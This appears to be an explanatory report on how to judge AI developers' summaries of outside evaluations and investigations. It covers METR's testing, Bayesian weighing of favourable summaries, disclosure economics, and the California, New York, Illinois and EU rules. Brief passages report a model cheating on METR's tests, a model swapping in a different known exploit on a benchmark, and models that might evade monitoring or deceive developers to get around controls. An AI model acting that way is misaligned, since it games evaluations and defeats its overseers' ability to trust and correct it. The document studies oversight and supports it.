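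More time would not solve everything. METR's difficulty with Sol came from the cheating and the shortage of long tasks. METR also thinks ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR similarly wrote that convincingly assessing whether a model could sabotage its developer might require working much more closely with the company. Embedding assessors in companies is one attempt to make that closer work possible.

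### Practice at five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public record of outside testing, at least with METR. METR lists twelve model evaluation reports that it produced with developers, and all of them cover models from one or both companies. It has also published three reports on Chinese models without the developers' involvement.

Anthropic tends to publish longer cards than OpenAI. Mowshowitz, reviewing OpenAI's July card in *GPT-5.6*, called it "a light read" by his standards and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. But a long card can still describe an outside test only briefly. OpenAI's paragraph on METR gave readers much more information than the sentence at the front of Anthropic's Fable 5 card.

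There is less evidence on Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's card of about 150 pages with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned tests without giving their results. That is one commentator's view of one release. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but that does not replace an outside test of a particular model.

METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models, but its list has no reports on models from xAI, Google or Meta. Other evaluators may have tested their models, so the list does not show that the three companies lack outside testing. But readers cannot compare these companies' system cards with a METR report, as they can for GPT-5.6.

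### Attempts to measure reporting

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, by tairc, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps were in training data, computing power used in training, and what happens to models after release. The 2025 edition also added indicators and companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became that much more secretive.

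The index measures how much a company discloses, so it is of limited use for judging outside evaluations. A company could score well while paraphrasing its evaluators badly. tairc adds that a 90-page document may disclose more than a short web page and still be less useful to someone looking for one decisive fact.

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. It is meant to let outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to interpret the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to recent releases. It argues that more experts should be able to see the details and suggest improvements, because testing methods are still immature and deadlines are sometimes tight.

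A standard like this can expose a missing baseline or an unexplained score. It would be much less likely to reveal that OpenAI had changed the grounds for METR's conclusion, because the paragraph looks complete by itself. Researchers would need a separate text from each evaluator to find such changes across many cards.

### The case for brevity

Developers have good reasons to leave some material out. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the product names and attack methods because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. OpenAI also bases its public account of safeguards on a longer internal report that includes details attackers could use.

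If published test questions or answers get into a later model's training data, the model may score well by remembering them, a problem known as contamination. An evaluator that spends months writing good questions therefore has a reason to keep them private. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models have to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends.

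The risk of revealing hazardous information or letting test questions leak into training data doesn't justify leaving out the testing dates, the model version, the number of attempts or who wrote the summary. For one of its unpublished biology tests, OpenAI reports the number of questions, who wrote them, how 12 experts scored and the threshold it used, without printing any of the questions. It could describe an outside evaluator's private test in the same way and let the evaluator approve the wording.

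## How far a favourable summary should change a reader's mind

A favourable summary is strong evidence only if a company with a serious problem would have been unlikely to get one. Readers can rarely look up that likelihood, but they can work out what it depends on and how much it changes with the quality of the review.

### Bayes' rule and the four steps

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance of a serious problem means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

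> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the company has a serious problem, and the evidence is a favourable summary:

> likelihood ratio = chance of a favourable summary if there is a problem ÷ chance of one if there is no problem

The further this ratio falls below 1, the more the summary should reassure the reader. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls such evidence neutral and bases his definitions of good and bad news on the same rule. If a company would publish the same reassuring paragraph whatever its lawyers found, the paragraph is neutral news, however sincere it sounds.

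Companies without a serious problem will usually get a favourable summary, so most of the uncertainty is about companies that have one. Their problem appears in the summary only if it gets through four steps. It has to be within the scope, the assessor has to be able to reach the evidence, the assessor has to recognise it, and someone has to disclose it:

> chance that the problem appears = in scope × reachable × recognised × disclosed

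Each figure is the chance that a problem which passed the earlier steps also passes this one. The choice of assessor has no figure of its own because it mostly affects recognition and disclosure. The last figure covers both redacting and shortening the report.

Accounting researchers have long used a shorter version. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it. AI reviews need separate figures for scope and access because the developer often negotiates both for each review.

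### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious problem. If there is no problem, a favourable summary is 95% likely, and the other 5% allows for false alarms. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a problem lost at any step always leads to a favourable summary.

| | Weak review | Strong review |
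|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Reachable | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Recognised | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disclosed | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a problem appears | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Chance of a favourable summary despite a problem | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Chance of a problem after a favourable summary | 17% | 8% |

For the weak review, multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 0.81 gives new odds of about 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 1.20 converts these odds to a chance of 17%, only slightly below the 20% the reader started with.

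None of the weak review's figures looks alarming on its own. A problem is more likely than not to pass each step, but about three-quarters of problems are lost at one step or another. The assessors in the two reviews are equally good at recognising a problem they can see. The strong review is more informative because of its scope, its access and what happens to its findings, and the company has a large say in all three.

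Readers who start with different beliefs should end with different beliefs, even if they agree about the review. Someone who began at 50% would end at 45% after the weak review or 27% after the strong one, while someone who began at 5% would end at 4% or 2%. People who argue about a summary may really be disagreeing about the company's earlier record, and the summary can't resolve that disagreement.

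The Gujarat pollution trial gives a rough real-world comparison. Under the old rules, 44% of readings broke the limits, and auditors passed about two-thirds of those. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to about 34%. The likelihood ratio was about 0.66, between the ratios for the two reviews in the example.

### Which step matters most

Because the four figures are multiplied together, raising the lowest one by a given amount helps most. In the weak review, scope is the lowest. If every problem were in scope and nothing else changed, the chance of a problem after a favourable summary would fall from 17% to 14%. Perfect access alone or perfect disclosure alone would lower it to 15%, and perfect recognition alone to 16%. In the strong review, recognition is the lowest, and perfecting it would cut the chance from 8% to 5%.

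Improving one step of a weak review does little, because problems still get lost at the other steps. A company that gives its assessor every document but asks the wrong question deserves only slightly more belief than one that also withholds documents.

Assessors can sometimes measure a step. OpenAI estimated that the early transcripts in the Hugging Face review held about 30% of the activity. If access in the strong review were 0.3 instead of 0.9, a favourable summary would leave the chance of a problem at 17%, no better than the weak review. But the share of records is only a rough guide to the chance of reaching a problem. A reviewer who reads three transcripts in ten may easily find something that hundreds of agents did, but may well miss something that one agent did once.

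The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose half of companies are open, with a 0.9 chance at every step, and half are guarded, with a 0.5 chance. The average for each step is 0.7, and multiplying four of these averages gives a 24% chance that a problem appears in the summary. The true average is 36%, because 66% of problems appear at the open companies and 6% at the guarded ones. Multiplying averages therefore makes summaries in general look less informative than they are, but it makes the guarded companies' summaries look much more informative than they are. A favourable summary from a guarded company should leave a reader almost exactly at 20%, so finding out which kind of company published the summary is worth some effort.

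A company may readily disclose a minor lapse but argue for weeks over a finding that could stop a product launch. If so, its record of disclosing small problems is weak evidence that it would disclose a large one. A broader review is more likely to cover a given problem, but it may leave the assessor less time for each question and so less chance of finding the problem.

### When a company can choose among reviews

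The calculation so far assumes that the company would have published a summary whatever the result. Suppose instead that it commissioned three strong reviews, independent of one another, and could publish any favourable one. A company with a serious problem would get at least one favourable result 73% of the time, and a company without one almost always would. A reader who knew this would put the chance of a problem at about 15% after reading the published summary, while a reader who did not know about the other two reviews would put it at 8%. With three weak reviews, the published summary would leave the chance at almost 20%.

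If the company published all three strong reviews and all were favourable, the chance of a problem would fall to about 1%, so the number of reviews is not in itself a concern. The 1% figure holds only if the reviews are independent, but reviews with the same scope and documents are likely to miss the same things.

The company's rule for publishing also affects what readers should conclude. If readers know that the company commissioned three strong reviews and publishes every favourable one, but only one appears, the other two must have been unfavourable. That would happen to 44% of companies with a serious problem and fewer than 1% of those without, so the chance of a problem rises to 94%, even though the published text could be identical to the one that justified 15%.

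Milgrom analysed a similar choice by a salesman who has more data about his product than a buyer can take in. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption protects the buyer if the buyer knows how much data the salesman has. Milgrom suggested studying a case where the buyer cannot verify that amount, but did not do so in that paper.

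Readers of AI companies' summaries often can't tell whether other reviews went unpublished. Under METR's terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, for instance, a company could withdraw without public notice. Disclosing how many reviews of the same question it commissioned can therefore help a company get full credit for a favourable one.

### Why silence might mean bad news

A company that publishes only a summary is usually withholding a full report, and that choice is also evidence. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should assume the worst about what it left out.

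*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague but cannot lie. If he promises "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have promised seven and charged more. If he promises nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

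The argument is called unravelling because silence becomes less attractive one step at a time. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would gain by revealing theirs. Once they do, the students who are still silent average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to reveal their grades. This continues until silence identifies the worst student.

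If the argument held for commissioned findings, a withheld report would be as bad as a report could be, because a company with a mediocre report would publish it to avoid being suspected of having a worse one.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, the seller can disclose and the buyer can check the claim, both at no cost, and the buyer knows that the seller knows the number. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. A law firm's report on an AI company is unlikely to meet all these conditions.

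### Why it often doesn't

In Verrecchia's 1983 model of costly disclosure, as Smith describes it, a company discloses only if its news is good enough to outweigh the cost. Suppose revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. Students with grades below 2.6 then stay silent, and readers correctly infer that silent students average 2.3. A student with 2.5 would gain only 0.2 by revealing it, less than the cost. If the cost rises to a full point, even the best student gains nothing after the cost. Everyone then stays silent, so readers can't learn anything about a student's grade from silence.

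Publishing the details of a law firm's investigation can do an organisation serious harm, as Baylor found when it lost legal protection for its files. Smith notes that the model is often criticised for assuming that publishing does as much harm when the news is good as when it is bad. A damning report usually gives plaintiffs more to use than a clean one, so a company with a clean report has a weaker excuse for withholding the details than the model implies. It still has some excuse, because publishing even a clean report can expose the files behind it.

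Smith explains that a company tends not to publish good news that would also help its competitors. This fits Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence about faster research, so a redaction may hide good news.

Unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has the information. Suppose half the students have no transcript to show. In equilibrium, students with a transcript stay silent if their average is below 2.83, and readers treat every silent student as a 2.83. A student with a 2.1 can therefore hide among those without one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops this idea and also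 finds that disclosure stays partial.

Testimony raises the same difficulty. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of the former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales, whose listeners had to judge what he knew as well as what had happened.

Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model where outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Once a company announces that a review has ended, the cost model fits better, because the company evidently knows the result. Dye's model suits reviews that nobody outside has heard of. An oral briefing falls between the two, because the directors know what the lawyers found but, if asked for the report, can truthfully say that none exists.

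### When lawyers always advise silence

If lawyers give every client the same advice and every client follows it, withholding the full report is not evidence either way. Real companies vary, so withholding is probably weak evidence of a problem. Suppose, again for illustration, that 15% of companies without a serious problem publish the full report, compared with 5% of those with one. Withholding it then raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 22%. If 80% of companies without a serious problem published instead, withholding would raise it to 54%. A reader therefore needs to know how often companies without a serious problem publish the full report before drawing conclusions from one company's decision to withhold it.

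The timing of the decision to publish only a summary is a better clue. A board that makes this decision before the investigation begins cannot be reacting to the findings, though it may already suspect what they will be. The NFL's case looks worse because the league dropped a written report that the engagement letter had called for. Similarly, a two-paragraph summary should arouse more suspicion if the company had promised a full report.

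Readers can also learn from a company's silence only about what the company knows. If the assessors missed a problem, the company would be as willing to publish the full report as a company without the problem. Willingly publishing a full report may therefore show that a company isn't concealing a known problem, but readers still have to judge from the report's scope and methods whether the assessors missed one.

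Readers have much more reason to be suspicious when a company omits something it could easily have disclosed. A company can state which dates the review covered, which topics it excluded, who chose the assessor and whether a written report exists, usually without revealing what any witness told a lawyer. *SEC v. Herrera* showed that disclosing this much need not forfeit legal protection, so fear of losing privilege is a poor explanation for leaving out the dates. Microsoft listed important exclusions in its May 2025 statement, but OpenAI listed none in its summary of the WilmerHale review. That omission should count against OpenAI more than its failure to publish the report.

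### Readers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires sceptical readers, and many people are not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or had not revealed. In theory, senders should end up revealing almost everything, because receivers should treat silence as bad news.

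Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent, judging by their actions and the beliefs they reported. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. So some senders stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers to judge their silence too leniently.

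In the grades example, if readers assume that a silent student is average, at 3.0, then everyone below 3.0 has a reason to stay silent. The silent students will then average 2.5, and readers will overrate them by half a grade point.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not receive repeated feedback, and readers of commissioned findings rarely receive any. The evidence that would correct them may take years to emerge, as it did with Baylor and OpenAI, and by then most people have stopped paying attention. A VoxEU column on similar research recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

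The experiment does not justify assuming the worst about every withheld report. A company may withhold one because its lawyers warn of lawsuits. Players in a laboratory do not have that reason, so their silence should be stronger evidence of bad news than a company's. Readers are likely to make the most serious mistakes about facts that are easy to disclose, such as a review's dates and exclusions. If a summary leaves these out, a reader may assume that the review covered everything, and a company may be counting on that.

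### Admissions, checkable claims and stated limits

An admission against interest, a statement that harms the person or company making it, deserves more weight than praise. A search that misses most problems can still be believable when it finds one, as long as false alarms are rare. For the weak review in the worked example, an unfavourable summary is 24% likely if there is a serious problem and 5% likely if there is none, which makes it almost five times as likely when there is a problem. It would raise the chance of a problem from 20% to 54%, whereas a favourable summary of the same review would lower it only to 17%. An unfavourable summary of the strong review would raise the chance from 20% to 76%.

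Investors seem to reason in a similar way. In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) studied how the stock market responded to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Forecasts of bad news were always informative, but forecasts of good news were informative only when managers added statements about the future that others could later verify. Managers added general comments, which Hutton and colleagues call "soft talk", about as often to good news as to bad.

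Much of a typical favourable summary is too vague to check. OpenAI's board, for example, called Altman and Brockman "the right leaders for OpenAI", which no later event could clearly disprove. Grossman makes the same point about a doctor who claims to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. Nobody can check that claim because it is unclear what "best" means, though anyone could check which medical school the doctor attended.

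A specific claim deserves more weight if somebody can check it and has a reason to, because a company that makes it falsely then risks getting caught. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" was precise, but outsiders learned how close the private estimate was to that figure only because METR had read it. A number that nobody checks can make a claim look firmer without making it more reliable.

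Grossman's analysis of warranties suggests that a company could back a claim with a warranty when the claim is too hard to check. Buyers may find it difficult to inspect how well a car was built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay if it does. An AI developer could similarly promise a remedy if a failure that its summary ruled out later occurs. Readers could rely on that promise without seeing the evidence, although it would work poorly for a failure too large for the company to compensate for.

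Stated limits help readers partly because they are small admissions that make the company's own finding look weaker. They also let readers replace a guess about scope or access with better information. Meta disclosed that its assessors had not examined whether its content moderation in India was biased. A reader interested in bias could then set the scope figure to zero and ignore the rest of the summary on that question. Without that disclosure, the summary would have been more reassuring but less useful. General disclaimers, such as a note that no review can find everything, give readers much less because a company can attach them to any review.

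Companies can also use admissions strategically, conceding minor faults to make a summary look candid. It can be hard to tell which admissions are against an AI company's interest. A statement that a new model is dangerously capable may worry regulators but also attract customers and investors. Actions are often easier to interpret. Microsoft disabled services for a government customer after its second review, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the allegations were baseless.

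### Two simple rules

Most readers won't estimate four probabilities before deciding what to believe, so they may want a simpler rule. The most cautious one is to ignore every commissioned summary, which leaves the reader's estimate at 20%. This works well for a favourable summary of a weak review, because the evidence supports 17% and the difference would rarely change a decision. It works badly for the strong review, where the evidence supports 8%.

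Ignoring all summaries works even worse when they contain admissions. A reader who did so would have missed the Baylor regents' admission of a "fundamental failure" and WilmerHale's conclusion that OpenAI's old board had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman, a finding that later testimony supported.

The rule would also affect what companies publish. In one possible outcome of Milgrom's model, the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom considers this unnatural because a sensible buyer would pay attention if the salesman offered precise information. If readers treated a detailed account as no more informative than two vague sentences, an AI company would have little reason to take on the legal risk of publishing the detailed account.

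An assessor's good reputation is some evidence that it can recognise a problem and will resist pressure to hide it, but that isn't enough reason to believe a summary. Even if an ideal assessor took over the weak review, and recognised and disclosed every problem it reached, a favourable summary would still leave a 13% chance of a serious problem, because the review's scope would still be 0.6 and its access 0.7.

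The Hugging Face review shows this limit. A reader who relied on METR's and Redwood's reputations would have trusted an early draft as much as the final report, although the investigators trusted the draft less.

Relying on names can also make a reader too dismissive of little-known assessors. If such an assessor publishes the test questions, the scores and the failed attempts, outsiders may be able to check the work for themselves, which they cannot do with a famous firm's one-sentence conclusion. Judging by name still favours the famous firm, and it encourages companies to pay for a well-known assessor when readers would learn more from an assessment with a wider scope.

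## What regulators can obtain beyond the summary

Officials who can demand documents can use a summary mainly as a guide to what to request, and do not have to estimate how much it left out. An investigator can learn from OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review that the firm had a mandate, collected documents, conducted interviews and reported the results to a committee. The investigator could then subpoena the mandate, the documents, the names of the witnesses and the committee's minutes. Privilege would protect some of this, but the investigator could still question the witnesses again.

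Regulators who rely only on the summary accept the company's choice of scope, dates and wording, usually on behalf of people who cannot check any of it. The law they work under determines whether they can obtain more, and under several of the new AI laws they mostly receive further summaries.

Four laws deal directly with the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also requires a yearly outside audit. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

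| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What the authority gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | Faster incident reports, similar summaries, and power to add reporting rules |
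| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar summaries, plus a redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries, and the redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Summarised reports, where necessary | Fuller reports, with documents and access to models on demand |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more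 than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

The developer can put these summaries in its system card. It does not have to name the evaluators, link to their reports or repeat their conclusions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Anthropic's remark that METR's testing "was consistent with" its own conclusion would arguably meet the requirement.

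The rule on redactions is stricter. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This amounts to a compulsory redaction statement, though the developer writes it rather than the assessor.

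However, the rule covers only what a company removes from a document it publishes. On a plain reading, the rule requires the company to keep the text it blacked out, but not the full assessment it summarised.

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. They also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovery, with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Act does not expressly entitle the office to the assessments themselves.

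The definition of a critical incident is narrow too. Most of its categories require harm, such as death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face incident, which began in a hacking test, met that definition.

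The state's attorney general has more power. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Other California law lets the attorney general subpoena records during an investigation, and a lawsuit gives access to the company's files through discovery. The five-year retention rule is most useful then. But SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes and probably some optimistic wording.

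Officials can also get information from a company's employees. SB 53 bars developers from preventing or punishing reports to the attorney general or a federal authority by employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. These reports can concern a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a summary omitted an evaluator's main objection can therefore tell an investigator which file contains it.

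Very little of this reaches the public. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. According to another analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

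New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, has the same rules on summaries, redactions and retention as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

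Two other changes give more discretion to New York's regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer needs the regulator's agreement to submit its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. More importantly, the regulator may consider adding reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for the evaluators' full reports, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

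Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, explains the law clearly, but its comparison with New York needs checking because it uses two thresholds that are not in the amended RAISE Act. For example, it gives New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, when the amended text has 50.

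The text from the Illinois General Assembly addresses several weaknesses of commissioned findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff. The developer must publish a high-level summary and the redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report.

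The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove copies. The audit also tests whether the developer complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe, so a developer could pass by fully following a weak safety plan.

The developer sends the redacted report to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the auditor's report, the Act again allows redactions, so a private auditor hired by the company may read more than the officials who enforce the law. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one in some cases, presumably through the attorney general's other powers.

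### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU system depends much less on what the company chooses to summarise. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

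Under the code, a developer writes a Model Report on the risks of each such model and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The office should receive the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring examples, but five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour.

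The code also requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. A developer that skips the evaluation must justify this to the AI Office. If outsiders did evaluate the model, the Model Report includes their available reports, subject to confidentiality agreements. The AI Office can therefore often compare an evaluator's report with the developer's account, as readers could with METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

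The public gets a summarised version, with material removed to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. Signatories promise to publish even this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could decide that publication is unnecessary and still follow the code.

If the AI Office doubts a report, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents behind it and any further information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a demand.

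The main objection to publishing more does not apply to these powers, because the AI Office has a duty of confidentiality and does not compete with the companies. No state law in the table expressly gives its regulator a comparable right to test a model.

### A law that required only a summary

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

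The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and an impact ratio for each category. For a tool that selects candidates, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of men and 30% of women go through to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. These summaries are much more precise than most AI companies' summaries, and readers can compare figures between employers.

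The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool predicts job performance. An employer can sometimes rely on data pooled from other employers, so the figures may not describe its own applicants. The employer also decides whether its software helps "substantially" enough for the law to cover it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that all the other employers had broken the law. An employer with nothing posted might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders could not tell which. The low count is therefore weak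 evidence about how many employers broke the law, but strong evidence that the law's transparency requirement gave job applicants little information.

A regulator with access to employers' records could have sorted these cases. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place.

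Waiting for complaints was a poor strategy for this law in particular, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and an employer that posts nothing gives them no figures to complain about. An AI regulator that waited for readers to object to a system card would have the same problem.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to pay for an independent yearly audit of their compliance and give the auditor access to their data and premises. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with a report on what it did about the auditor's recommendations.

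Platforms may remove confidential passages from the public copy, but they must send regulators the complete report and their reasons for each removal. Illinois could have copied this rule. When the first reports came out in late 2024, readers could see what each auditor had tested and where it had found fault, although some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. The platforms also chose and paid the auditors, a conflict of interest that publication did not remove.

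### How prosecutors treat a company's own investigation

American prosecutors and securities regulators have dealt with commissioned findings for decades. They reward companies for investigating themselves but do not promise to accept what they find.

Companies that cooperate with federal prosecutors can earn cooperation credit, meaning a lighter penalty or sometimes no charges. Under the Justice Manual, the prosecutors' handbook, a company earns credit by disclosing the relevant facts, including who was involved, and does not have to give up privilege. For full credit, it must share important facts its lawyers learned in interviews, but it can withhold the lawyers' notes and advice. This rule follows the Supreme Court's distinction in *Upjohn* between facts and communications. But as in *Herrera*, a company that reads its notes aloud to officials may lose protection for them.

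Prosecutors can learn far more than the public without seeing a privileged report. When General Motors settled the ignition-switch case in 2015, for example, federal prosecutors credited it with continuously supplying "unvarnished facts" from its internal investigation. They also charged it with concealing the defect from its regulator, a harsher conclusion than the one in the report GM had published.

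Officials also examine the investigation itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2001 Seaboard Report explains when the agency would give companies credit. It asks whether outside directors oversaw the review, whether the law firm had worked for the company before, whether anyone limited the review's scope, and whether the company produced "a thorough and probing written report". An oral briefing like the one in the WilmerHale review would count against a company on the last question, but would not disqualify it. The Justice Department's guidance on compliance programmes similarly asks whether an investigation was properly scoped, independent, objective and documented.

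Summaries tend to omit these facts. A board that expects to seek credit from prosecutors later has a reason to record them from the start, even if it never publishes them. The incentive is weaker for matters that are worrying but legal, such as a breakdown of trust between directors, because prosecutors give no credit for explaining them. Much of what people want to know about AI companies falls into this category.

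### When a summary breaks the law

A summary can also create liability. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the ban on half-truths does not cover pure silence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but he tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

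Suppose a company tells investors that an independent review "found no safety problems" but omits that it barred the reviewers from examining its main product. The statement could be a half-truth if the omission would matter to a reasonable investor and the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A company that never mentioned the review would usually not violate the rule against half-truths. The law therefore gives companies a reason to state a review's limits, but also a reason not to mention the review.

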